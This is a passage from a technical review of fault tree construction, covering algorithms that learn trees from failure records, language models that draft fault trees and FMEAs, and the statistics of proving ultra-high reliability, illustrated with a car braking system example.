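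If the controller sometimes fails but has no column, the log will contain a failure to brake with zeros in all three cause columns. The algorithm would treat this row as an empty cut set and delete all the other cut sets, because each of them contains the empty set. A person reading the row would learn that the table lacks a cause.

### Testing for causes

*LIFT*, an algorithm by Nauta, Bucur and Stoelinga (2018), uses a statistical test instead. It starts with the top event alone, tries every combination of the other events as inputs to a gate beneath it, and uses the test to choose one. It then repeats the process for the inputs of that gate. The table needs a column for each intermediate event, so for the car someone would have to log "neither sensor reports the pedestrian". The algorithm could then place that event and "brake fails" under an OR gate, and add an AND gate beneath the first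 event with the two sensors as inputs.

The Mantel–Haenszel test, which the algorithm uses to narrow down possible causes, compares like with like. Suppose the log also records whether the windscreen wipers were on:

| Weather | Wipers | Demands | Failures to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | on | 900 | 18 |
| Rain | off | 100 | 2 |
| Dry | on | 1,000 | 1 |
| Dry | off | 9,000 | 9 |

Taken together, these figures make the wipers look dangerous, because the car fails on 1 per cent of demands with the wipers on and 0.12 per cent with them off. But in rain it fails on 2 per cent of demands either way, and in dry weather on 0.1 per cent either way. To detect this, the test splits the records into groups that agree on the other events. In group $k$, let $a_k$ be the number of failures with the wipers on, $E_k$ the number to expect if wipers and failures were unrelated within that group, and $V_k$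 the variance of that number. Apart from a small correction that some versions include, the statistic is

$$M = \frac{\big(\sum_k (a_k - E_k)\big)^2}{\sum_k V_k}.$$

Here $a_k$ equals $E_k$ in both groups (18 in rain, 1 in dry weather), so $M$ is zero. Pooling the two groups would give an $M$ of about 45, far above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level.

The check for causation protects against a false cause only if the log includes the true one. If nobody records the weather, for example, the check wrongly accepts the wipers as a cause. Even so, Linard and colleagues consider it the algorithm's main advantage, since few other methods have one. However, the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of events because it tries every combination.

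### Evolutionary search

Linard and colleagues' own method avoids the exhaustive search and needs no columns for intermediate events. It starts with two trees, one with all the basic events under a single AND gate and the other with them under a single OR gate. In each round, the algorithm changes trees at random. It can add or delete a gate, switch a gate between AND and OR, disconnect or reconnect a basic event, move a basic event to another gate, or swap branches between two trees. The trees that best reproduce the top-event column go through to the next round. The search ends when a tree matches every record, when the best tree stops improving, or after a fixed number of rounds.

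For the car, the algorithm starts from "C or R or B" and needs only one lucky change, which adds an AND gate and moves C and R beneath it.

A wrong tree can score highly because the score is the share of records for which the tree predicts the top event correctly, and failures are rare. In the table above, the tree "C and R and B" never predicts a failure but still gets 99.56 per cent of the records right. The tree "C and R", which omits the brake, is wrong on only 100 demands in ten million. A search that stopped at 99.999 per cent would miss one of the two ways the car can fail.

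Scoring only accuracy also does nothing to keep the trees small. Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic inference of fault tree models via multi-objective evolutionary algorithms*, therefore have their algorithm, FT-MOEA, minimise three quantities at once. The first is size, the number of basic events and gates. The second is the data error, the share of records with the wrong top event. The third, the cut-set error, compares the tree's minimal cut sets with those extracted from the records. Write each list of cut sets as a matrix, with a row for each cut set and a 1 for each basic event in it. If $M_D$ comes from the data and $M_F$ from the tree, the cut-set error is

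$$\phi_c = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M_D M_F^{T} M_F M_D^{T})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\big[(M_D M_D^{T})^2\big]\,\operatorname{tr}\big[(M_F M_F^{T})^2\big]}},$$

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. The error is zero if the two lists match. Four candidate trees for the car score as follows:

| Tree | Size | Data error | Cut-set error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (C and R) or B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C and R | 3 | 0.00001 | 0.11 |
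| C and R and B | 4 | 0.00441 | 0.25 |
| C or R or B | 4 | 0.0212 | 0.23 |

The missing brake shows up in the cut-set error but barely in the data error. The last two trees are larger than "C and R" and worse on both errors, so the algorithm ranks them below it. Neither of the first two trees is better than the other on all three measures, so the algorithm keeps both. The final choice is a tree with small errors and a small size.

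### Bayesian networks and time logs

Linard and other colleagues also published a method in 2019 that first learns a Bayesian network. As Lim and Gascard describe it, the method uses a heuristic search to find the arrows between events, estimates each event's probability table from the records, and applies rules to translate the tables into gates. If an event almost always occurs when both of its causes do and almost never otherwise, its table becomes an AND gate. The method copes well with noise because the pattern doesn't have to hold in every record. But the data must include columns for the intermediate events, and people have to specify in advance some arrows that must or must not exist.

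Translating a Bayesian network into a fault tree can lose information about linked failures. The Bayesian network can give the radar a higher miss rate when the camera network has missed, but no AND or OR gate can express that. An analyst interested in dependence would do better to keep the Bayesian network.

Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues start from time logs of when each part failed and was repaired. Their algorithm writes a new row whenever any part changes state and then applies the extraction rule. The times also show how long parts last and how long repairs take, so the same log provides both the fault tree's structure and its probabilities. However, the algorithm uses only which parts were broken at each moment, so it can't detect that two faults are dangerous only in a particular order.

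In the main test, Lazarova-Molnar and colleagues simulated 10,000 failure and repair times from a tree with eight basic events, and the algorithm found every minimal cut set. The simulated parts were out of service about a sixth of the time, so the data contained many combinations of faults. The method is meant mainly for systems that are not safety-critical, including much factory equipment, where faults are common and cost little.

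### How well the search recovers known trees

Jimenez-Roa and colleagues tested FT-MOEA on six published fault trees with 6 to 13 different basic events. The main case was a 23-element tree for a spacecraft propulsion system, taken from NASA's handbook. From 250,000 simulated records, the algorithm found a 14-element tree with zero data error in about 20 minutes. When it minimised data error alone, as Linard and colleagues' method does, the search took about four hours, produced trees of as many as 100 elements and never reached zero error.

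When the researchers added up to six basic events that had no effect on the system, the three-objective search also removed them all, while the single-objective search did so inconsistently. However, in a comparison on three of the trees, only the version that minimised the two errors but ignored size found an exact solution every time.

Shorter trees aren't always easier to understand. A tree for the risk of COVID-19 infection on building sites shrank from 33 elements to 13 and lost most of its original intermediate events. The algorithm added new gates without names, so the researchers had to work out what they might mean, and they named one "existence of COVID-19".

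The method was slower on larger trees because listing their cut sets takes a lot of computation. When Jimenez-Roa and colleagues started the search from a poor tree with 98 elements, the first three rounds took about three days. Lim and Gascard report that a later version saves time by exploiting symmetries, such as interchangeable parts, but they still regard large systems as a significant challenge. Industrial trees are far larger, so success with 13 basic events does not show that the method can handle them.

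### What the simulated tests can show

These results depend heavily on how the researchers generated the data. They took an expert-built tree, drew the value of each basic event at random, and computed the top event from the tree's gates. In their worked example, every basic event had a probability of 0.5. They also made sure that every possible combination of basic events appeared and that no record was wrong.

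With such data, the extraction rule alone gives the exact minimal cut sets, which is the hard part. When Jimenez-Roa and colleagues started the search from a tree that listed those sets under an OR gate, its error was zero before the first round, so the search only had to shorten it. The 14-element tree is a good simplification of those sets, but it adds no new information about the spacecraft.

A failure probability of 0.5 also makes rare events common. If the braking system's failures were independent, the camera network, the radar and the brake would all fail together about once in 500 million demands, but at a probability of 0.5 each, they would do so in one record out of eight. Jimenez-Roa and colleagues accept that complete data are virtually impossible to obtain for complex systems, and they call for tests with incomplete data. Linard and colleagues' tests on seven published trees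 were more realistic in one respect, because they used the published failure probabilities and simulated ten million records for each tree.

The independent draws are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to estimate a probability. Records made this way contain no shared causes, so they can't be used to test whether a method would find one. The three objectives wouldn't reward a method for finding one either. For example, the tree "(C and R) or B" has zero error whether the sensors miss together 2,000 times or 44,000 times. These experiments therefore show that an algorithm can recover a known formula, but not whether it can discover how the parts of a real system depend on one another.

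A more informative test would simulate rain that affects both sensors, leave the weather out of the table, and compare the learned tree's top-event probability with the failure rate in new records. In the braking example, the tree would fail this test even though its gates were all correct. An analyst could then keep the gates and replace the product of the separate miss rates with the joint miss rate from the same log, as in Tolo and Andrews's method for dependent events.

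### Incomplete and missing records

Two papers from the group behind the time-log method measure the effects of imperfect data. In *Data-driven extraction and analysis of repairable fault trees from time series data*, Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar (2022) train a classifier on known combinations of faults to predict whether the system would fail under combinations that have not occurred yet.

Their small example shows how far such guesses can go beyond the data. Five parts allow 32 combinations, of which the log contains seven. Five more follow logically, because the system must work if every part does, and must fail if the broken parts include a known cut set. The classifier has to guess the other 20. The extraction rule had found the cut sets {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, and after the guesses they became {1, 4} and {2, 4}. Part 3 was broken in all ten records, so the data could not show whether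 its failure mattered. There was no real evidence for including it in the first tree or for leaving it out of the second.

Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar then simulated two larger systems, a computer with two processors and a control centre that keeps trains a safe distance apart. The table gives the share of the true minimal cut sets that each method found:

| System and method | 10% of the data | 50% | 90% |
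|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, extraction only | 11% | 40% | 92% |
| Computer, with classifier | 42% | 55% | 98% |
| Rail control, extraction only | 13% | 48% | 78% |
| Rail control, with classifier | 35% | 66% | 83% |

The classifier helps most when data are scarce. The paper also reports accuracies of about 99 per cent in all these cases, but that figure means little because very few of the possible combinations of parts are minimal cut sets. A method can miss most of the minimal cut sets and still classify nearly every combination correctly.

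Missing cut sets make a system look safer than it is. With a tenth of the data, extraction alone underestimated the computer's unavailability (the probability that it is out of service at a given moment) by a factor of about 20,000. Adding the classifier shifted the errors toward overestimates, which are more cautious but were sometimes extreme. For the rail system with a tenth of the data, the average estimate was about 200,000 times too high. The classifier also treats the basic events as independent once the top event is known, so it cannot be used to learn about linked failures.

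An earlier paper, Niloofar and Lazarova-Molnar (2021), *Data-Driven Modelling of Repairable Fault Trees from Time Series Data*, deals with gaps in the log. When a row lacks the state of a part, a regression model predicts it from the time, the states of the other parts and the top event. For the rail system, 96 per cent of the predictions were right, so with 5 per cent of the entries missing, only about one entry in 500 would have been wrong after the gaps were filled. Yet the method found only 71 per cent of the true cut sets and overestimated the unavailability by a factor of about 26,000, probably for the same reason as in the braking example, where a single wrong row turned a harmless fault into a cut set. With 40 per cent of the entries missing, it found only 27 per cent of the true cut sets.

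Missing data caused smaller errors for less reliable systems. For a simple simulated system with an unavailability of 0.0216, the estimate was 0.0274 with 5 per cent of the entries missing and 0.0383 with 40 per cent missing. Errors of that size might be acceptable in a factory. The method does worst on highly reliable systems, where safety analysts would most like to use it.

### Domestic heaters and other real systems

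Verkuil and colleagues ran the largest test on real data, using records of Dutch domestic heaters from 2015 to 2020. Each of the 31 million daily reports contained readings from 27 sensors and recorded whether any of 11 failures had occurred.

Sensor readings are not ones and zeros, so the first step was to find a threshold for each sensor. Suppose a fraction $p_1$ of the records show the failure and $p_0$ do not. The entropy,

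$$E = -(p_0\log_2 p_0 + p_1\log_2 p_1),$$

is 1 if the two are equally common and 0 if only one occurs. The algorithm picks the threshold that reduces the average entropy of the two resulting groups the most. For a warning about the water that the heater supplies, the best threshold for the lowest temperature of the returning water was 21 °C. From then on, the algorithm treated "21 °C or less" as an event that either happened that day or did not.

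The second step was a modified version of *LIFT* that allowed at most three inputs per gate. Verkuil and colleagues replaced the Mantel–Haenszel test with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, like the error correlation between the car's sensors. Unlike the Mantel–Haenszel statistic, phi doesn't grow with the number of records. But it also doesn't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies it, so the wipers would again look like a possible cause.

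The algorithm produced 44 trees, each within minutes. Those for two warnings about water temperature had correlations of about 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. The heater issues the first warning when its supply-water sensor reads 0 °C, and the main event in the learned tree was a supply-water reading of 0 °C or less, so the algorithm had recovered the rule that triggers the warning. This is a useful check that the method works, though again on a rule that the engineers already knew.

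For most of the other failures, the best correlation was between 0.21 and 0.35, and for one the algorithm found no meaningful tree. Verkuil and colleagues had balanced the data so that about half of the records showed the failure. If a gate also predicts the failure in half of the records, a correlation of 0.3 means that its predictions are correct for 65 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best tree for "no flame signal" used 20 of the 27 sensors and had a correlation of only 0.30. The failures may have causes that no sensor measures, or they may be partly random.

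Faulty sensors also affected the trees. Some occasionally reported 327.67 °C, the highest value they can store. As a result, one tree for the supply-water warning included the events "boiler above −34 °C" and "outside temperature above −11 °C", which make sense as causes of a cold-water warning only if one knows about the false readings.

Learning the trees required considerable human input. The manufacturer's engineers had chosen the sensors and defined the 11 failures. The researchers removed impossible readings and paired each failure with the same heater's most recent normal day. Because of this pairing, the probabilities in the trees are not daily failure rates, which someone would have to estimate separately. Specialists at the manufacturer confirmed that the trees contained meaningful relationships and that the important sensors appeared for failures they already understood. They could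 not confirm this for failures they did not understand, which are the cases where a learned tree would be most valuable.

Other tests on real systems relied on people in similar ways. Linard and colleagues learned a tree for nozzle failures from 9,000 records and eight possible factors. The tree got 99.7 per cent of the records right, and specialists approved it. The value of that score depends on how often the nozzles failed. If they failed in 0.3 per cent of the records, a tree that never predicted a failure would have scored the same. Repeated runs can also give different trees with equal scores, so a specialist may have to choose among them. An older method from Siemens researchers reads maintenance reports, but it needs a partly finished tree to start from.

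Starting from a partly finished tree may be the most practical way to use these algorithms. When Linard and colleagues fixed the top two layers of each simulated tree and let the search fill in the rest, the search ran up to ten times faster and was more than 95 per cent accurate. An engineer who is sure of the main branches can fix those and use the records to look for details nobody thought of.

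### Time order and causes

In the heater study, the daily summaries still don't show whether the pressure fell before or after the temperature did, and a correlation between the two doesn't show which caused the other.

De Fazio, Depaire and colleagues address both limits in *Inferring failure processes via causality analysis* (2026). They infer causal relationships from event logs, which preserve the sequence of events, to build what they call a predictive fault tree. The tree follows a fault in one component through the errors and failures it causes in others, and includes environmental conditions such as temperature and pressure.

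Environmental data could matter most for linked failures. In the braking system, a column for rain would let an algorithm find the shared cause that makes both sensors miss, but only if somebody had decided to log rain. So far the evidence is a proof of concept on a simulator where the researchers set the causes themselves, so it doesn't yet show that the method can find unknown causes.

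## Can a language model draft the fault tree?

A language model can draft a fault tree that gives the same results as the experts' tree, but in the best demonstration so far, experts had supplied the failure modes, the probabilities and the common-cause groups. When models have to find the causes themselves, they leave some out and invent others.

Unlike the algorithms in the previous section, which learn from failure records, a language model works from text. It has learned from its training data how cameras, radars and brakes usually fail, and it can read the design documents for a particular car. Like an expert, it can therefore draft a tree before the car is built. But no design document contains how often this radar misses pedestrians that this camera network has missed, so the model can't supply that rate any better than the expert can.

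A language model's general knowledge might help it suggest a cause that the documents don't mention, such as heavy rain, but it might also lead the model to include a lidar in the fault tree for a car that has none.

### From documents to gates

*Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical process, which Idaho National Laboratory is developing for reactors. For the car, the model would first read the design documents and list the functions and parts. It would then link them, recording that either sensor alone can trigger the brake. Next it would choose each part's failure modes from a fixed list based on existing fault trees. An analyst would check this outline, add what is missing and delete wrong links. Fixed rules then turn the outline into gates. The failures of several parts go under an OR gate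 if all the parts must work, and under an AND gate if any one of them is enough.

Design documents are usually too long to give to the model whole, so a program retrieves the passages that seem relevant. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) varied the retrieval settings while using GPT-4o to write part of a reactor's safety documentation. With a low relevance threshold, the text included too many features common to nuclear plants. With the strictest threshold, it left out details of the actual building, such as its wind and snow loads.

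To check a draft, Kim, Souza and colleagues propose comparing its minimal cut sets with those of an expert's tree, because two trees can look different and still have the same logic. Precision is the share of the draft's cut sets that also appear in the expert's tree. Recall is the share of the expert's cut sets that the draft contains. Suppose the experts' tree for the car includes the wet connector W, with a probability of 0.0001, so its cut sets are {C, R}, {B} and {W}:

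| Draft | Precision | Recall | Top event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same logic as the experts' tree | 100% | 100% | 0.00031 |
| Leaves out the wet connector | 100% | 67% | 0.00021 |
| Puts the two sensors under an OR gate | 50% | 67% | 0.03 |
| Invents a lidar that misses 1% of pedestrians | 67% | 67% | 0.00011 |

The three faulty drafts have the same recall, but their top-event probabilities range from about a third of the experts' figure to about 100 times it. The invented lidar is more dangerous than the wrong gate because its result of 0.00011 looks like good news, so people are less likely to check it for mistakes than the wrong gate's 0.03.

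This comparison also treats the experts' tree as correct, so the model's precision would fall if it found a real cause that the experts had overlooked. Kim, Souza and colleagues have not yet tested their process against expert-built trees.

### Fault trees that models have drafted

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had ChatGPT suggest causes of hazards for three versions of a simple system and concluded that such models might be useful to analysts. In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction*, Rychkov, Picoco and Caleca (2024) asked Microsoft's Copilot for the fault tree of a system that needs two of its three components. Any two component failures cause such a system to fail, so it has three minimal cut sets, but Copilot's tree included only two. If each component failed independently with probability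 0.01, the tree would underestimate the probability of system failure by about a third. A short program could catch this error by checking the tree against the stated requirement for all eight combinations of working and failed components.

In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) ran GPT-4 on four short system descriptions, 15 to 20 times each. One aircraft needed both of its air-conditioning packs to maintain the cabin air, so the failure of either pack was enough to cause the loss of that function. GPT-4 put the two failures under an AND gate, as if both had to fail, even though it correctly explained that both packs were needed. If each pack failed with probability 0.001, this error would change the branch's calculated probability from 0.002 to 0.000001. In the tree for an aircraft's wheel brakes, GPT-4 never included the emergency brake unless prompted.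 Clegg and colleagues usually needed five to ten attempts to correct an analysis, and the corrections worked well only if the analyst already understood the system. Most people in their group still preferred this to doing all the work by hand.

Two years later the results were much better, at least for a well-specified task. In *Automated Fault Tree Generation with a Constraint Driven Large Language Model*, Kim and Kim (2026) gave a customised GPT model the piping diagram and written description of a Korean reactor's auxiliary feedwater system. The model's fault tree had the same top-event probability (0.0000145) and number of minimal cut sets (6,184) as the expert-built one. Twenty separate sessions gave identical results, and Kim and Kim report similar success on other systems of the same reactor type.

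This is progress in drafting. At the Gösgen plant, engineers had to write libraries of component definitions before their tool could generate a tree, while Kim and Kim's model worked from an ordinary diagram and prose, though it also received a list of failure modes, the probabilities, the common-cause groups and the modelling conventions. The test therefore couldn't show whether the model would identify a cause that nobody had listed. Kim and Kim acknowledge that gaps in the failure modes supplied can carry through to the tree. They did not measure how much time the method saves.

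A model with less help made more mistakes. In *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2026) had GPT-4o analyse the emergency cooling system of Millstone 1, a closed American reactor. The resulting diagram is related to a fault tree, but it starts from what the system must achieve and traces what each function needs. In five runs, GPT-4o identified every goal and function in the reference model and invented very little. But it missed one to three components each time, and where functions branched into components it got 4 to 11 per cent of the gates wrong. The source documents came from a published risk study of the plant, so human analysts had probably already picked out much of what mattered. Marandi and colleagues write that the method cuts the work from months to days, but this is a general estimate rather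 than a timed comparison.

JFTA-Bench, the collection of fault trees by Wang and colleagues, tests whether a model can use a finished tree to locate every fault by questioning a simulated user. The user gives vague answers and sometimes takes back an earlier one, and a case lasts 41 turns on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found all the faults in 54 per cent of the cases. Wang and colleagues blame most failures on poor planning. A model's score on this task may not reflect how well it drafts trees.

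### Failure-mode tables and hazard studies

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. It is a table that starts from each part and lists how it can fail and what happens then. Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment*, tested the first step, listing the parts, on about 70 types of equipment. From general knowledge alone, Llama 3 named 18 per cent of the parts in the experts' tables. With 15 expert tables for similar equipment as examples, it named about 60 per cent, but 43 per cent of its entries matched nothing in the experts' lists. The finished table would omit all the failure modes of any part the model missed.

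Llama 3 is an old model, and a current one would presumably know more, but the gap still suggests that much depends on a company's own documents. *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* (2026) found a similar effect in its reports on aircraft faults, where supplying FMEA knowledge raised the model's coverage of causal chains from 34 to 71 per cent.

Language models are better at extracting facts from a document than at judging risk. *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) compared tables drafted from car system diagrams with expert-validated answers. The drafts were 92 per cent accurate on signals and component categories, but 70 to 90 per cent on the scores for severity, occurrence and detection.

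The largest test of risk judgement concerns cars. Under the industry's safety standard, engineers describe a hazardous event, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could avoid the harm. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a risk class. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 such cases from industrial projects, all about a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, and gave a test set of 1,000 to nine models.

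The models nearly always named the right people at risk, but did badly on the causal chain, where the best score was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues explain that the models left out details such as curves and slippery roads. In their printed example, a model failed to mention that the road ran downhill. The printed scenario doesn't mention a slope either, so the models may never have received some of the facts they left out.

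The errors in risk classes are harder to excuse. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.26 on a measure that gives rare classes the same weight as common ones, while a few hand-written rules scored 0.17. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts rated the situation easy to control and assigned class B, but a model rated it hard to control and assigned class D, the strictest.

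That mistake was at least cautious, but the models also classified 15 per cent of the cases that needed a safety class as needing none. The share rose to 41 per cent when Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first.

Invented features are easiest to see in the chapter that GPT-4o wrote for Sinha Roy and colleagues. It described a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a test facility that can host at most 20 megawatts, but the draft gave the reactor's power as 600 megawatts. It also included boric acid control and an emergency core cooling system, neither of which was part of the design. Like the invented lidar, the invented cooling system adds protection that doesn't exist. The draft also left out important facts about the facility, partly because the software couldn't read tables or images.

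The safety analysts who reviewed the chapter nevertheless estimated that starting from it would save about half the time. They did not measure the saving, and their estimate applies to a descriptive chapter rather than a fault tree. A better draft was probably possible, because GPT-4o was well behind the leading models by then and people without safety expertise had written the prompts.

One way to reduce omissions is to make the model fill in a form. In Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues' *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a program follows STPA and creates a blank for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each blank or explain why it doesn't apply. For the car's brake command, it would have to consider a command that is missing, unnecessary, badly timed or too short. Other checks flag vague wording and references to unverified standards,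 because models sometimes cite standards that don't exist. With models from five vendors, the tool produced 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. However, the model itself lists the controllers, so the program creates no blanks for any controller the model omits.

Published results may also overstate how well the models would perform on a new car. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, ten of them on fault trees. They found that the models repeatedly missed rare hazards and produced generic or duplicate entries. They also warn that many tests use public examples, which the models may have seen in training.

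### Does drafting remove subjectivity?

Some researchers hope that language models will make risk analysis less dependent on personal judgement. *Domain-specific large language model-driven risk analysis of battery energy storage systems* (2026) gives this as its aim. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), a review, lists reduced subjectivity as a benefit of automated scoring, but inconsistent scores as a weakness of language models.

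Much of the judgement moves to another step. Someone still chooses the documents, draws the system boundary, writes the instructions and decides which proposed causes to keep. In Kim and Kim's test, experts made most of these choices before the model started, and their choices helped make the results of the twenty sessions agree.

Consistency is still useful because human teams can differ so much on the same system. But agreement between two teams is even weaker evidence that they are right if both used the same language model.

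Reviewers may also anchor on the draft, keeping their judgement close to the first answer they see. Given a neat tree, they are more likely to check the events already on it than to ask what could go wrong, as they would have to if they started from a blank page. Polished writing probably makes this worse. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) found that model-written engineering documents could closely resemble experts' work and still contain unsupported estimates and needless detail.

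Anchoring may have affected even the expert labels in *SAFARI*. Two engineers reviewed each case separately and agreed about 90 per cent of the time, but the cases came from earlier workshops that had already produced the answers. To test for anchoring directly, researchers could delete a known cause, such as the wet connector, from a draft and count how many reviewers put it back. A second group could start from a blank page to show how many engineers think of the cause unprompted.

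Having a language model do the review as well doesn't solve the problem, because a model tends to repeat its own errors. When Clegg and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its answer for the cabin air system, it corrected one wrong gate but not the one for the air-conditioning packs. A more capable reviewer helps. Tetteh and colleagues had pairs of models analyse the risks of their own drafting tool, and the stronger pair found all eight rules the researchers had derived for governing it, while a weaker pair found three.

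*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (Shentu and Trapp, 2026) reverses the order of work. The analyst first draws the tree, in this case for a car's lane-keeping system, and the model then suggests further causes. This keeps the analyst from anchoring on a model's draft, and a poor suggestion wastes only the time needed to reject it. But the analyst has to write the first version, which a language model could produce quickly.

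## How much data is needed before data can replace judgement?

A car maker that doubts its experts' estimates can test the parts instead. The amount of testing depends mainly on how rare the failure is. Ten thousand demands give a good estimate for a camera network that misses one pedestrian in a hundred, but testing against the strictest aircraft targets would take hundreds of thousands of years.

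### The rule of three

Suppose a part has met $n$ demands without failing. If it fails with probability $p$ on each demand, and the demands are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance is only 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Any higher failure probability would make the failure-free record even less likely. The manufacturer therefore needs about 300,000 demands without a failure to support the figure of 0.00001 for the car's brake.

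A brake that only just meets the target has a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, while one ten times better than the target has a 74 per cent chance. The manufacturer can also continue the test after a failure, but the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 17 after ten. With one failure, the brake would need about 474,000 demands in total.

For equipment that runs continuously, the evidence is counted in hours instead of demands. Showing that it meets a target of one failure in a billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years to accumulate that many hours.

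### Targets that testing cannot reach

Aircraft designers do face such targets. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the best-known paper on the subject twenty years earlier.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test flight software whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies at once would wait an average of about 114,000 years for the first failure. Even with 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

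One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from the bugs that programmers find and fix. In an earlier experiment with six programs, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

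Running the tests faster than real time helps if the software rarely receives an input. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program with one input a month could reach the target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. This could help test emergency braking, where demands are rare. At that speed, 300,000 simulated demands would take about eight hours. But someone also has to establish the correct response to each demand, which often takes longer than running the program. The camera network also processes images continuously, and any of them could make the car brake unnecessarily.

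Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a clean record predicts. If an assessor starts out with no preference among failure rates, and the software then runs for $T$ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{survives } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{T}{T+t}.$$

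After 1,000 hours without failure, the software has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about one chance in a million of surviving a billion. Evidence about the development process or similar programs can justify more optimism, but Littlewood and Strigini saw no way for it to make up a difference of several orders of magnitude. The software may well meet the target, but nobody can demonstrate that it does.

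According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, even though it acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Testing for joint failures

Separate tests of the camera and the radar cannot show how often both miss the same pedestrian, however many tests the manufacturer runs. It has to count paired demands, meaning demands on which it tests both sensors. By the rule of three, 15,000 paired demands without a joint miss would support the fault tree's figure of 0.0002, which comes from multiplying the two sensors' separate miss rates.

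But two independent sensors would probably fail that test, because they would average three joint misses in 15,000 demands. Counting the misses in a larger test works better. Ten joint misses in 50,000 demands, the number expected under independence, would give an upper bound of 0.00034 on the probability of a joint miss, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.01. Strong dependence takes far fewer demands to detect, and about 1,000 would usually be enough at a correlation of 0.3.

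Larger cut sets require far more data. If three independent events each have a probability of 0.001, all three occur together once in a billion records on average. The records used by an algorithm that learns trees will therefore almost never include the combination it needs. Even three million records without a triple failure would only put an upper bound of one in a million on its probability, which is a thousand times the probability under independence.

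Butler and Finelli show that a long test with no joint failures can easily mislead testers about independence. Suppose three programs vote, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A 100-year test would have a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. If the testers took this as proof of independence, they would calculate a failure rate for the system about 300 times too low. No feasible experiment can confirm independence for programs that hardly ever fail, although experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute it for programs that fail fairly often.

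### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference lets the assessor use what the engineers knew about the brake before the test, which the rule of three leaves out. The assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$, and updates it with the test record. Engineers can rarely justify a whole distribution. They may be 90 per cent confident that the brake meets its design goal, without being able to say how likely each value above or below the goal is.

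Conservative Bayesian inference needs only this partial belief. Of all the priors that fit the stated belief, the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes this principle and applies the method to driverless cars.

For the brake, let $\varepsilon$ be the design goal, $\theta$ the engineers' confidence that the brake meets it, and $b$ the less demanding limit that the safety claim requires. After $n$ demands without a failure, the worst prior has two points. It puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, where a brake that meets the goal is least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ just above $b$, where a brake that breaks the claim is most likely to produce one. This gives

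$$P(p \le b \mid n \text{ successes}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

Take a goal of one failure in a million demands and a claim of one in 100,000. To be 95 per cent confident in the claim, the assessor needs this many demands without a failure:

| Prior confidence that the brake meets its goal | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571,000 |
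| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

Operating evidence makes the bad values of $p$ less plausible, and the stronger the prior belief, the less evidence is needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that this could reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount. The last row of the table involves no testing, because someone who is already 95 per cent sure that the brake does better than the goal is at least as sure that it meets the easier claim.

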